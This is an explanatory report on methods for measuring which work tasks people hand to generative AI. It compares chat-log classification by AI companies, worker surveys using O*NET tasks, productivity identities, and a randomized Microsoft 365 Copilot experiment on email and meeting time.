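# Measuring which work tasks people delegate to AI: chat logs, surveys, time-use diaries and experience sampling

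## What it means to delegate a task to AI, and what has to be measured

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults and found that 45% of workers aged 18 to 64 used it for their job in May 2026. This figure counts a worker who asks a chatbot for a better headline the same as one who has it write whole reports, and it does not show whether either of them now spends less time on anything. To find out which parts of people's jobs AI does, researchers have to look at units smaller than the worker and separate the different things that "use" can mean.

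### Assistance, delegation and substitution

A task is a unit of work that belongs to a job. For example, a market analyst at a retail chain writes a research report every month, which takes ten hours.

In assistance, AI helps with a task that the worker still performs. For example, the analyst writes the report and asks a chatbot to suggest headings and correct the grammar. In delegation, a person hands all or most of a task to AI. For example, the analyst gives the chatbot the sales figures and a short brief, gets back a finished report and reads it before sending it on. Substitution occurs when AI does work that a person would otherwise have done, so that people spend less time on the task for the same output. If the analyst now spends two hours on a report that used to take ten, AI has substituted for eight hours of human work.

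Delegation often leads to substitution, but not always. The analyst might hand over the report and then spend ten hours checking the numbers and rewriting the conclusions, or might have the chatbot write an extra report on a competitor that nobody would have written otherwise. Neither frees any human time. Assistance can also substitute for a little work. If help with grammar saves an hour, the report takes nine hours instead of ten, though nobody would say that the analyst had handed it over. Substitution has to be measured for a given output because an analyst who cuts each report from ten hours to two and then writes five a month instead of one works as long as before, even though each report takes a fifth of the human time.

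Economists make a similar distinction. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo separate technology that makes workers more productive in tasks they already do from technology that lets capital (machines and software) do tasks workers used to do, because the two affect demand for labor differently. Firms more often describe their own use in the first way. In US Census Bureau survey results summarized in Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, 44% of firms that use AI said it augments their workers, and 10% said they use it to replace tasks. Most firms that had automated tasks said they had automated a "small number" of them. The survey relied on managers' descriptions and did not measure hours.

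### Tasks and the O*NET database

A job consists of several tasks, and a new technology rarely suits all of them. An analyst, for example, also meets suppliers and trains new staff, and AI may change that work very little. Bick and colleagues found that 81% of computer programmers use generative AI for their job, but no single task in their data had a usage rate above 70% across all occupations. Occupations reach high rates because they contain several tasks that AI suits fairly well, and a worker who uses AI for just one of them counts as a user.

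The tasks in a job can also change while its title stays the same, so counting only job titles misses some changes in work. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, found that computerization was associated with less routine work and more nonroutine cognitive work. Changes within occupations whose names stayed the same made up almost half of the effect they estimated on demand for college-educated workers.

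To study tasks, researchers need a list of them. Most of the American work uses O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Its most specific entries are the 18,838 statements in the *Task Statements* file, each about a particular occupation. Above these are work activities, which different occupations can share. The version that Bick and colleagues use has four nested levels of work activities: 2,040 detailed, 332 intermediate, 37 general and 9 broad. O*NET uses the word "task" only for the statements, but researchers commonly call the work activities tasks too.

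The analyst's report is an example of this nesting. Its detailed activity is "Prepare research reports". O*NET groups this under the intermediate activity "Present research or technical information" with nine others, including "Prepare analytical reports" and "Present medical research reports". The intermediate activity belongs to the general activity "Documenting/Recording Information", which covers entering, transcribing, storing or maintaining information. At the top level, O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* puts it under "Performing Complex and Technical Activities", a broad group that also includes repairing machinery.

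The choice of level affects what a study can find. At the general level, a research report falls in the same category as a nurse's note of a patient's weight, and O*NET rates 894 occupations on that category. A high rate of AI use there would not show which kind of documenting AI helps with. At the detailed level, "Prepare research reports" and "Prepare research or technical reports" are separate entries, and a person or program classifying a piece of work may have little basis for choosing between them.

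The list also changes. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, the file that records how the activities are nested, had grown to 2,087 detailed activities by a 2026 release, and the website shows 41 general activities. Some of the 41 had no finer activities beneath them in an earlier release, which is probably why Bick and colleagues count 37. Each update covers only part of the database. According to O*NET's *What's New?* page, analysts revised the detailed activities of 205 occupations in August 2026, out of roughly 900. If AI adds a task to an occupation or removes one, the list may not show the change for a while.

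### Five quantities

With tasks defined, a full account of what AI does at work would need five quantities for each of them.

1. How common the task is. Bick and colleagues measure this by the workers who perform it, which can differ a good deal from the hours it fills. A task that takes someone five minutes a week counts as much as one that takes all day.
2. The task adoption rate: among workers who perform the task, the share who use AI for it. For "Prepare research reports" the rate was 61%. (A platform's chat logs yield something else, the share of its conversations that concern a task.)
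3. How much of the task AI does. The analyst who asks for headings and the analyst who asks for the whole report both count toward the 61% if they do so regularly.
4. How much human time the task takes before and after, for the same output. Time after has to include writing the request, waiting, checking and correcting.
5. What would have happened without AI.

The last of these is easy to leave out, but a comparison of before and after can't replace it. The analyst's report might take less time this year because the company bought a better sales database, or because the manager asked for a shorter report. Autor and colleagues faced the same difficulty with computers. Their ideal experiment would have used two identical, closed economies, with a steep fall in the price of computing in only one of them. Since that experiment is impossible, researchers use similar workers, tasks or firms without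 the technology as a comparison.

Goldschlag gives an example of how a comparison can mislead. Employment might fall in occupations where AI could do much of the work, but because of work-from-home policies common in those occupations rather than because of AI. Asking firms directly becomes less useful over time, because a company that has used AI for years will also have made other investments around it, and its managers can no longer tell whether AI or those investments changed the number of staff.

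Even estimates of how many people or firms use AI depend on how the question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about its use in any business function. The share of firms that said yes rose from 10% to 17%. Workers may also use AI without knowing it when it is built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

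### The output identity

Bick and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to connect the first two quantities to economic output. They multiply a task's share of the work in each occupation by that occupation's share of total employment, then add up the results over occupations to get ω, the task's share of all work in the economy. Before AI, every task yields one unit of output per unit of work, so total output is 1.

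AI then arrives. Among the workers who perform a given task, a share a adopts it, and their productivity in the task rises by a proportion g. The adopters now produce 1 + g and everyone else still produces 1, which makes the average for the task 1 + a × g. Weighting each task by its share of work and subtracting the original output leaves the identity:

gain in output = sum over all tasks of (ω × a × g)

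The total gain is the sum, over all tasks, of task share times adoption rate times productivity gain. Here is the calculation for an invented economy with two tasks.

| Task | Share of work (ω) | Adoption rate (a) | Productivity gain for adopters (g) | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing reports | 20% | 60% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Stocking shelves | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | | 4.0% |

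Reports contribute nine times as much as shelf stocking here, although they make up only a fifth of the work. But shelf stocking is the larger task, so wider adoption there could change the result. If half of the shelf stockers adopted AI, with the same gain of 10%, shelf stocking would contribute 4.0% and overtake reports. An adoption rate therefore means little without the task's share of work.

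The productivity gain is also easy to confuse with the time AI saves, which is a smaller percentage. A worker whose productivity rises by 30% needs 1/1.3 of the original time for the same output, so the ten-hour report takes about 7.7 hours, a saving of 23%. Saving half the time corresponds to a productivity gain of 100%. The identity gives the same 3.6% whether the employer takes the gain as more reports in the same hours or the same reports in fewer hours, although the two feel very different to the person writing them.

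Bick and colleagues can estimate ω and a from their survey. For g, they suggest workers' own estimates of the time they save, experiments on selected tasks, or exposure scores. Much of the difficulty lies in estimating g, which depends on how much of the task AI does, how long the human part takes and what the worker would have produced without AI. The model also holds task shares fixed, but managers may order more reports if reports become cheaper, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that new technology can create new tasks. Finally, the model assumes that everyone who adopts AI for a task gains equally. If the people with most to gain adopt first, which seems likely, their g will overstate what the rest would gain. The identity is useful for seeing which measurements matter and how they combine, but any error in g carries through to the result.

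### Exposure scores

An exposure score is a prediction of how much AI could affect a task or an occupation, made without observing anyone use AI. As Bick and colleagues describe them, the scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024 rest on a judgment, for each task, of whether a language model with the abilities of GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity. A task scores one if it passes this test and zero if it doesn't, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that pass. Felten and colleagues compared the abilities that an occupation requires with those that AI systems already had, and Webb looked for overlap between job tasks and patents. In the identity, such scores are guesses about g and contain no information about a. Real scores only partly match real adoption. Bick and colleagues show why the two can differ by adding a simple decision to their model,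 in which a worker adopts AI for a task only if the gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. People may therefore make little use of AI for a high-scoring task because it involves confidential data, because they lack the computer skills, or because the prediction was wrong. Conversely, the invented report task would score zero because its gain of 30% falls well short of doubling productivity, although 60% of the people who do it use AI.

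### Five ways to observe use and time

Researchers have five main ways to observe what people do, and each measures only some of the five quantities. None allows a comparison with what would have happened without AI unless the study is designed to include one.

Chat logs are the main form of platform telemetry, the usage records that AI providers collect automatically. Researchers sort the conversations in these logs by task. Software records of working time show which programs a person has open on a work computer and for how long, so researchers can compare the hours before and after the person starts using AI. In a task-list survey, workers mark which tasks on a list they do and which they use AI for. A time-use diary is a person's record of everything they did over a day, in order, with start and end times. In experience sampling, people answer a prompt several times a day about what they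 are doing at that moment. In the related daily diary study, they fill in a short questionnaire once or a few times a day without accounting for every hour.

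## Chat logs from AI platforms

Companies that run chatbots usually keep records of users' conversations. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Microsoft (Copilot) and Google (Gemini) have sorted large samples of these records by the kind of work in them. The logs contain the requests themselves, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. The samples are also large enough to include tasks that few people do. Google's has 14.7 million interactions, whereas a national survey typically has thousands of respondents. Logs also provide data quickly. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and its June 2026 report included data from early that month.

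Studies of chat logs usually report a chat share, the share of a platform's conversations or messages that falls under a given task. A task adoption rate, by contrast, is a share of workers. If 2% of conversations concern research reports, those conversations might come from many analysts who each ask once a month or from a few who ask all day.

### From a conversation to a chat share

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic analyzed conversations with Claude, such as one in which the market analyst pastes in the month's sales figures and asks for a report. The study began the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports on AI and work. Handa and colleagues first sampled one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024, all from the individual Free and Pro plans. The week before Christmas is hardly a typical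 work week, and they acknowledge that seven days may not represent a longer period.

The next step protects privacy. Clio, Anthropic's analysis tool, has Claude read each conversation and record attributes such as the task, and the researchers work with the totals. A task appears in the results only if it has at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Google adds more safeguards, described in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026). Filters strip contact details, financial records and health information from the text. Gemini then summarizes each conversation, the system discards the full text, and Gemini summarizes groups of similar conversations. Google drops any group with fewer than ten users.

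These safeguards make the statistics harder to interpret. A task may be missing from the results because nobody uses AI for it or because too few people do to pass the threshold. A classifier that works from a summary also can't use details the summary left out.

Claude then screens out chats unrelated to work by answering yes or no to whether a conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task. This is a loose test, and when Handa and colleagues examined the remaining chats, 23% were not work, and between 5% and 10% were coursework. A chat about planning one's own meals counts toward the tasks of dietitians, and one about planning a holiday counts toward those of travel agents. Handa and colleagues consider this acceptable because such chats still involve tasks that some occupation performs. That defense is reasonable for studying what people get AI to do, but weak for studying which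 parts of jobs have moved to AI.

Assigning the task is harder, because O*NET's list of nearly 20,000 task statements is too long for the model to read at once. Handa and colleagues arranged the tasks in a tree. A small language model turned each statement into a vector of 768 numbers, with similar vectors for statements with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then put similar statements into groups of about 40. Claude proposed broader headings for each group, merged duplicates, placed every task under the heading that fitted best, and renamed the headings to match their contents. Each level of the tree is meant to be larger than the one above it by the same ratio. With 12 headings at the top and 19,530 tasks at the bottom, the middle level should have √(12 × 19,530) ≈ 484 headings, and it has 474.

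To classify the analyst's chat, Claude picks one of the 12 top headings, then one of the headings under it, then a single O*NET task. If it picks the wrong top heading, it can't reach the right task. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar overall results.

The next step is to assign each task's conversations to occupations. When several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of its conversations. If three occupations share a task with 900 conversations, each gets 300, even if all 900 came from people in one occupation.

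Handa and colleagues checked Claude's labels by hand on 150 conversations. They judged the label acceptable for 95.3% at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of O*NET tasks. With so few conversations, sampling error alone means the last figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. The test was also fairly lenient, because a label can be acceptable without matching the one a person would have chosen independently. The conversations came from users who had sent feedback to Anthropic, and those users may differ from the rest.

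Classification errors also matter more for rare tasks than the average error rate suggests. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies all 1,000 conversations about a task in a sample of one million, but also assigns 0.1% of the other 999,000 to that task. Those 999 errors would make up about half of the conversations counted under it.

To test Google's system, its researchers had Gemini write conversations about known tasks and measured how often the system identified the right task. They also compared agreement among human raters with and without the AI's ratings, and asked people whether they approved the AI's labels. Iscenko and colleagues report that the classifiers did at least as well as human experts, but have more confidence in the results for broad groups of occupations than for narrow tasks. The invented conversations are probably easier to classify than real ones, since a model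 that starts from a task description is unlikely to leave out clues to the task.

The last step is to publish shares. Since shares must add up to 100%, greater use of AI for one task lowers the shares of all the others, even if people use AI for those just as often as before.

### What each platform counts

OpenAI's main study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues. Microsoft's is *Working with AI* (2025), in which Tomlinson and colleagues analyzed about 100,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot. To see which activities went well, they also analyzed another 100,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The four companies made different choices at nearly every step.

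| Platform | Unit counted | Categories | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Whole conversation, with one task each | O*NET task statements | 16–23 December 2024 | Free and Pro plans |
| ChatGPT | Single message, read with the ten before it | Work or not, topic, intent, O*NET work activities | Up to mid-2025 | Personal plans |
| Copilot | Whole conversation, possibly divided among several activities | O*NET intermediate work activities | January–September 2024 | US users of the free chatbot |
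| Gemini | Interactions, grouped into clusters of similar ones | O*NET occupations and tasks; time-use categories outside work | 6–19 April 2026 | Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, unpaid programming interface |

Counting messages instead of conversations can reverse the ranking of tasks. Suppose the analyst sends 20 messages in one conversation about the report, while a colleague opens five chats and sends one message in each to translate an email. Reports then make up one conversation in six (17%) but 20 messages in 25 (80%). If the analyst also asks for a meeting invitation in the same conversation, Anthropic's 2025 method assigns the whole conversation to one task, while Microsoft's can divide it between the two. Handa and colleagues checked whether people who open many short chats distort their results by counting accounts instead of conversations, and found little difference across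 broad groups of occupations. That check doesn't show how a count of messages would compare.

The categories used to label messages matter just as much. The ChatGPT study used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label messages by topic, intent and common definitions of job tasks, among other things, according to a post in the newsletter forklightning by co-author David Deming, a Harvard economist. In nearly every occupation, the most common work activities were documenting or recording information and making decisions or solving problems. Even among educators, documenting came ahead of "training and teaching others". Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that use is "so general that it applies to every job".

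That may be right, but it is hard to tell from categories as broad as those at O*NET's general level. People in two occupations could ask for quite different things and still have the same leading activity. Anthropic's task statements can reveal such differences, but with more classification errors.

### What the newest logs contain

The share of use that is for work varies widely across platforms. In Google's data from April 2026, work accounted for 14% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode. According to Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025), 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Claude is used more for work. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends, with the rest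 for work and coursework.

The share of messages that are about work can fall even as their number rises. In the ChatGPT data, the work share fell from 47% to 27% over a year, but if the total number of messages grew by more than about 75%, people were sending more work messages at the end of that year than at the beginning.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, includes later months. It covers personal accounts from July 2024 to September 2026, and its downloadable files give the monthly share of messages for each of O*NET's intermediate activities. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

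Programming has been the most common use in Claude's logs from the start. Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, and 10.3% to the next largest group, arts, design and media. In Google's US data, computer occupations also account for a much larger share of work use than of employment, as do business and finance occupations. The reverse is true of home health aides and fast food workers.

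Anthropic's June 2026 report adds a simpler classification, based on what Claude produces. Documents and reports are the most common output of work conversations, at 20%, followed by explanations at 9%, email drafts at 7%, and analyses and summaries at 6%. The output can be identified directly from the chat, while the occupational task it belongs to has to be inferred. But a document could be a sales report or the minutes of a meeting, so this classification can't replace classification by task.

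Businesses also use these models through programming interfaces, which let them build a model into their own software. Anthropic's index first included interface use in its September edition (Anthropic, 2025). The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers use from November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of consumer conversations and almost a third of interface traffic, iAfrica reports, and much of that was writing and changing code. Office work makes up a larger share of use in Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent for people who don't program, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. *How people are using Claude Cowork*, also from Anthropic, sorts 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 into 20 kinds of work. The largest is "business process and operations", which includes tasks such as pulling together scattered updates.

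Google's headline result is the share of each occupation's tasks that people use Gemini for. Iscenko and colleagues count a task as covered if at least 25 people worldwide used Gemini for it during the two weeks. About 20% of all O*NET tasks meet this threshold. Among occupations with at least one covered task, the median occupation has 21% of its tasks covered. Only 3% of all occupations have at least three quarters of their tasks covered. Iscenko and colleagues describe AI use at work as broad but shallow.

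However, this measure is a poor guide to how much a typical worker uses AI. If 25 people in an occupation of a million ask Gemini about a task, that task counts as covered, just as it would if half the occupation used Gemini for it every day. Coverage also depends on the sample size and the threshold. Handa and colleagues required 15 conversations from five accounts and found that 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered. Google, with a larger sample and a stricter threshold, found about 30%. Iscenko and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure of 49%, which combines several reports, but caution against comparing these numbers directly. Adding more conversations would be expected to produce some of the rise from 36% to 49%, even if nobody had changed how they use Claude.

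The dates of a sample can affect the ranking too. Google's two weeks included 15 April, the US tax filing deadline, and financial analysts ranked among the most overrepresented occupations. Iscenko and colleagues note that tax questions may have raised the figures for related occupations. Such an effect may be large, since in Anthropic's daily data, US tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. The Economic Index used to rely on single weeks, such as 5 to 12 February 2026 for its March edition (Anthropic, 2026). Continuous sampling removes much of this problem.

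Two studies of scientists, published a day apart in November 2026, show how much these choices can matter even for one line of work. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis was the focus of 33.7% of Claude sessions, against an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages about science. Scientists may choose Claude for data and ChatGPT for text, but the contrast could also come from the methods, because one study counts sessions, the other averages messages over people, and they use different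 lists of activities.

### Coding chats for delegation

A chat share for research reports leaves open whether the analyst asked for a few headings or the entire report. To find out, Handa and colleagues had Claude assign each conversation to one of five patterns. They grouped two of them as automation:

- Directive: the user hands over a task with minimal interaction, for example by asking Claude to format a document.
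- Feedback loop: Claude does the task and the user reports back what happened, for example by pasting in one error message after another.

The other three count as augmentation:

- Task iteration: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together.
- Learning: the user asks for an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks Claude to check work that already exists.

Automation made up 43% of conversations and augmentation 57%. Human checkers agreed with Claude's choice of pattern for 90.7% of 150 conversations.

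The directive pattern comes closest to delegation, and validation is clearly assistance, but the other patterns fit these terms less well. If the analyst gets a complete report from Claude and closes the chat, the conversation is directive. If the analyst first asks for one more table, it may become task iteration and count as augmentation, although Claude wrote the whole report both times. After the directive conversation, the analyst might also rewrite all but two paragraphs of the report. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that people edit outside the chat window, which could make the true share of augmentation higher than 57%.

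The boundary between automation and augmentation has also become less clear. In the 2025 taxonomy, asking for more concrete metrics in a marketing draft is an example of task iteration, which counts as augmentation. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop with a user who asks for an edited email to be "more casual", which looks like much the same behavior but counts as automation.

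*Working with AI*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, classifies each conversation twice, once by the activity the user is trying to accomplish and once by the activity the AI performs. For example, when someone asks how to get a printer to work, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the AI is explaining how to use it. The most common user goals were gathering information and writing, while the AI mostly provided information, wrote, taught and advised. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

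Labeling the user's goal and the AI's action separately avoids a mistake that can occur with a single label. If an analyst asks how to build a chart in a spreadsheet, a study with one label might record that AI was used to prepare reports, when the analyst prepared the report and the AI taught the analyst how to make the chart. When the goal and the action match, as when the AI drafts the report, the AI has at least performed an activity that belongs to the analyst's job. The method doesn't measure how much of the job's work that draft replaced.

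OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages by intent. Users are "asking" when they want information or advice, "doing" when they request an output or action, and "expressing" when they request neither. A summary by United Nations University gives the 2025 shares as 49%, 40% and 11%. Doing made up 56% of work messages. But correcting a report's grammar and writing the report both count as doing, and two thirds of the messages about writing were requests to modify text that the user supplied. Much of the "doing" in writing is therefore what this report calls assistance.

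Nonroutine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, makes up almost 65% of work use in Google's data. Iscenko and colleagues found that less than 10% of these conversations were attempts to automate a task from end to end. More often, people asked for partial drafts, reviews, ideas or information. This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 43% for automation, because Anthropic counts a request to format a document as automation, whereas Google's figure covers only nonroutine cognitive work and only attempts at a whole task.

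More recent work at Anthropic keeps the two-way split and adds a scale from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides by itself. In the company's June 2026 report, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and change files, scored an average of 0.37 points higher than ordinary chats and Cowork sessions. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kinds of output, and the rest because they asked for different kinds. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt.

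So a platform's delegation rate depends partly on which of its products the researchers include. Even in Claude Code, people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which draws on about 400,000 sessions. Liao and colleagues looked for human involvement in follow-up messages and found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. The logs don't show whether scientists accepted the answers to the other two thirds, checked them elsewhere or gave up on them.

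### Estimating the time a chat saves

None of these codings measures hours. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic tried to estimate them from the logs. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a skilled person without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut the time for a typical task by about 80%.

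They first tested the estimates by rewording the question to see whether Claude gave similar answers about the same conversation. It largely did, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The second test used software tasks from open-source projects where developers had recorded the hours they spent. Claude saw only a short description of each task, yet it ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts. This is better evidence, but it covers only programming, where the model could have read many comparable examples, and it checks only the time without AI. Recorded hours for a software fix can't confirm how long the analyst would take to write a market report, or how long the analyst spends correcting Claude's.

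A time saving of 80% looks larger when expressed as a productivity gain of 400%. Either figure can change a lot if the chat leaves out some of the human work. Suppose Claude estimates that the analyst's report would take ten hours without AI, and the chat lasts half an hour. The apparent time saving is 95%, a twentyfold speedup. If the analyst then spends five hours checking numbers and rewriting, the real saving is 45%, and productivity has risen by about 80%. If nobody would have written the report without AI, using AI saved no time.

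Failures reduce the time that AI saves. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that Claude makes tasks that need a college education 12 times faster and high-school-level tasks 9 times faster, and that it succeeds at 66% of the college-level ones. As a rough calculation, suppose every college-level attempt takes a twelfth of the original time, and the person does the whole task by hand after each failure. The average time is then 1/12 + 0.34 ≈ 0.42 of the original, so the speedup falls from 12 times to about 2.4. Real failures may waste less time, since a partly useful answer still saves some work and a person may quickly notice a bad one. The success rate is also Claude's own judgment, because Anthropic obtains it, along with its measures of complexity, skill, purpose and autonomy, by asking Claude the same set of questions about every conversation.

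These estimates also apply to tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, probably because they expected it to help. Applying them to all the work in an occupation would assume the same gain on tasks that people have so far done without Claude.

### Who and what the logs leave out

Chat logs omit people who don't use AI and the tasks that AI users do without it. A platform can count the analysts who ask it for a report but not those who write one unaided, so it can't calculate an adoption rate from its logs alone. Surveys can include both groups. If an analyst drafts a report with ChatGPT and checks the figures with Claude, each company's logs record only part of the work.

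Users of one platform can also differ greatly from the workforce. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users in 2026 and linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to their logs. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. Some of this reflects who answers surveys and the exclusion of infrequent users, but Claude's usage has a similar occupational skew. Women in the sample had a share of automated sessions 7.3 percentage points lower than men in similar occupations. A change in who uses Claude could therefore change the overall automation share even if no individual delegated more or less.

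The same survey shows that inferring a user's occupation from a chat is unreliable. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions fell under management occupations. Anthropic explains that managers use Claude for tasks other than managing. When a manager asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula, for example, the session counts toward a technical occupation. Studies such as Liao and colleagues', whose users had enrolled as academic researchers, avoid this problem, but each covers only one group.

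Much of the AI use that employers pay for is also missing. Handa and colleagues excluded all business accounts, and the data Google classified contain neither paid use of the programming interface nor use of Gemini in Workspace, its office software. Anthropic's newer data on its programming interface cover only customers who connect directly, not those who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, as PPC Land points out. OpenAI publishes company use separately, by industry and business function. When an employer buys a company plan, its staff may move their work chats out of their personal accounts. The work share in the consumer data then falls, even though the staff use AI as much as before or more. Firms are also most likely to have built AI into routine processes through employer accounts, so consumer logs may well miss some of the most thorough delegation.

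Outsiders have had little chance to check findings from chat logs, because the companies hold the conversations and decide what to release. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR design and run their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic released the aggregate results and believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The groups could try different questions and classifications, but they had to use Anthropic's tool and study Anthropic's users, so they couldn't test how the selection of people affected the results.

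The largest gap in chat logs is what happens after the chat ends. A log doesn't record whether an analyst sent Claude's report to a manager, rewrote it or threw it away, or how the analyst used any time saved. Some researchers have started to fill this gap by asking users. In *AI in Science*, for instance, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined Gemini logs with a survey of over 600 scientists, who said they put most of the time they saved into more research.

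## Software records of working time

Chat logs record only what people do in the chatbot. Other software can also record what they do afterward, such as when a market analyst returns to a spreadsheet, an inbox or a weekly meeting. Microsoft collects such records from its Office programs, employers collect them with monitoring software, and market research companies collect them from volunteers' home computers. The records usually lack the content of the work. They might show that the analyst spent 40 minutes in Word, but not the request for a report that a chat log would contain. However, they also cover people who never get access to AI, who can serve as a comparison group.

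### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on Microsoft 365 Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email (Outlook), meetings (Teams) and documents (Word), and is a different product from the free Bing chatbot. It can summarize an email thread, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting.

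When the experiment began in September 2023, a firm could buy at most 300 Copilot licenses. Each firm set aside at least 50 to assign at random and recruited at least twice as many workers as it had licenses to assign. Half of the workers received one. License holders did not have to use Copilot. The researchers followed each worker for at least four months before the licenses were assigned and up to 24 weeks afterward, then compared the change among license holders with the change among the other workers at the same firm. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects both groups, such as a busy season that brings everyone more email.

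Dillon and colleagues converted Microsoft's records into hours by grouping workers' actions into sessions. An Outlook session begins when a worker opens an email and continues as long as the worker opens another within 15 minutes. Word sessions follow a similar rule, based on typing and other changes to a document.

| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of receiving a license | Effect for regular users |
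|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in Outlook | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email threads replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Hours in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Days to complete a document with several authors | 12.0 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

Only the changes in Outlook hours and in the days needed for a shared document are statistically distinguishable from zero. People who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 31% less time on email.

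The two effects differ because many license holders rarely used the tool. About 10% never used it, and the average holder used it in 41% of weeks. The estimate for regular users is the effect of a license divided by the share of workers who became regular users because of it. The published figures imply that this share was about 36%, and 1.29 hours divided by 0.36 is about 3.6 hours. This calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time, so 3.6 hours is too high if they saved some. The 1.29-hour estimate is safer because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

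Workers spent less time on email but answered about as many threads as before, and just as quickly. This comes close to substitution, though the researchers couldn't see how good the replies were.

Some of the fall may also come from the 15-minute rule. If the analyst opens emails at 9:00, 9:12 and 9:24, reading each for a minute and working on the report in between, the session runs from 9:00 to 9:25. If the analyst reads all three at 9:24 instead, the session lasts three minutes, although the reading takes just as long. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions. Regular users also opened about 21 fewer emails a week, out of roughly 158, probably because they read summaries instead. Reading a summary in Copilot's separate chat window wouldn't count as Outlook time.

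The records don't show what people did with the hours they saved. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, which is any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without using Outlook. A long meeting or a lunch break counts. Time in Word and Teams barely changed, so the hours must have gone to other programs, to work away from the computer or to rest. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found in a survey of Korean workers that people took most of the time they saved as leisure on the job.

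### Why email changed and meetings did not

People used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can transcribe and summarize meetings, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Frequency of use alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of which activity Copilot changed most.

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that people may want more meetings when each hour of meeting produces more, and the extra meetings could cancel out any time saved. In that case the mix of meetings should change, but it hardly did. Attendance at large meetings rose a little, mostly in the first month, when many firms were holding training sessions on Copilot.

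They favor coordination as the explanation. The analyst can decide alone to read a summary of a long email thread, but cutting the weekly meeting from an hour to 20 minutes requires the agreement of everyone who attends. Similarly, an analyst can write faster, but becoming the main author of more reports depends on a manager. In the experiment, the number of documents people completed stayed about the same. License holders became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which a person can do without asking anyone.

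The median participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot license, so few teams could have reorganized their work around the tool. Dillon et al. tested whether this mattered by comparing workers who had many licensed close colleagues with workers who had few, and found no significant differences. The test was weak because even in the group with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. Randomly assigning Copilot to whole teams would be a stronger test.

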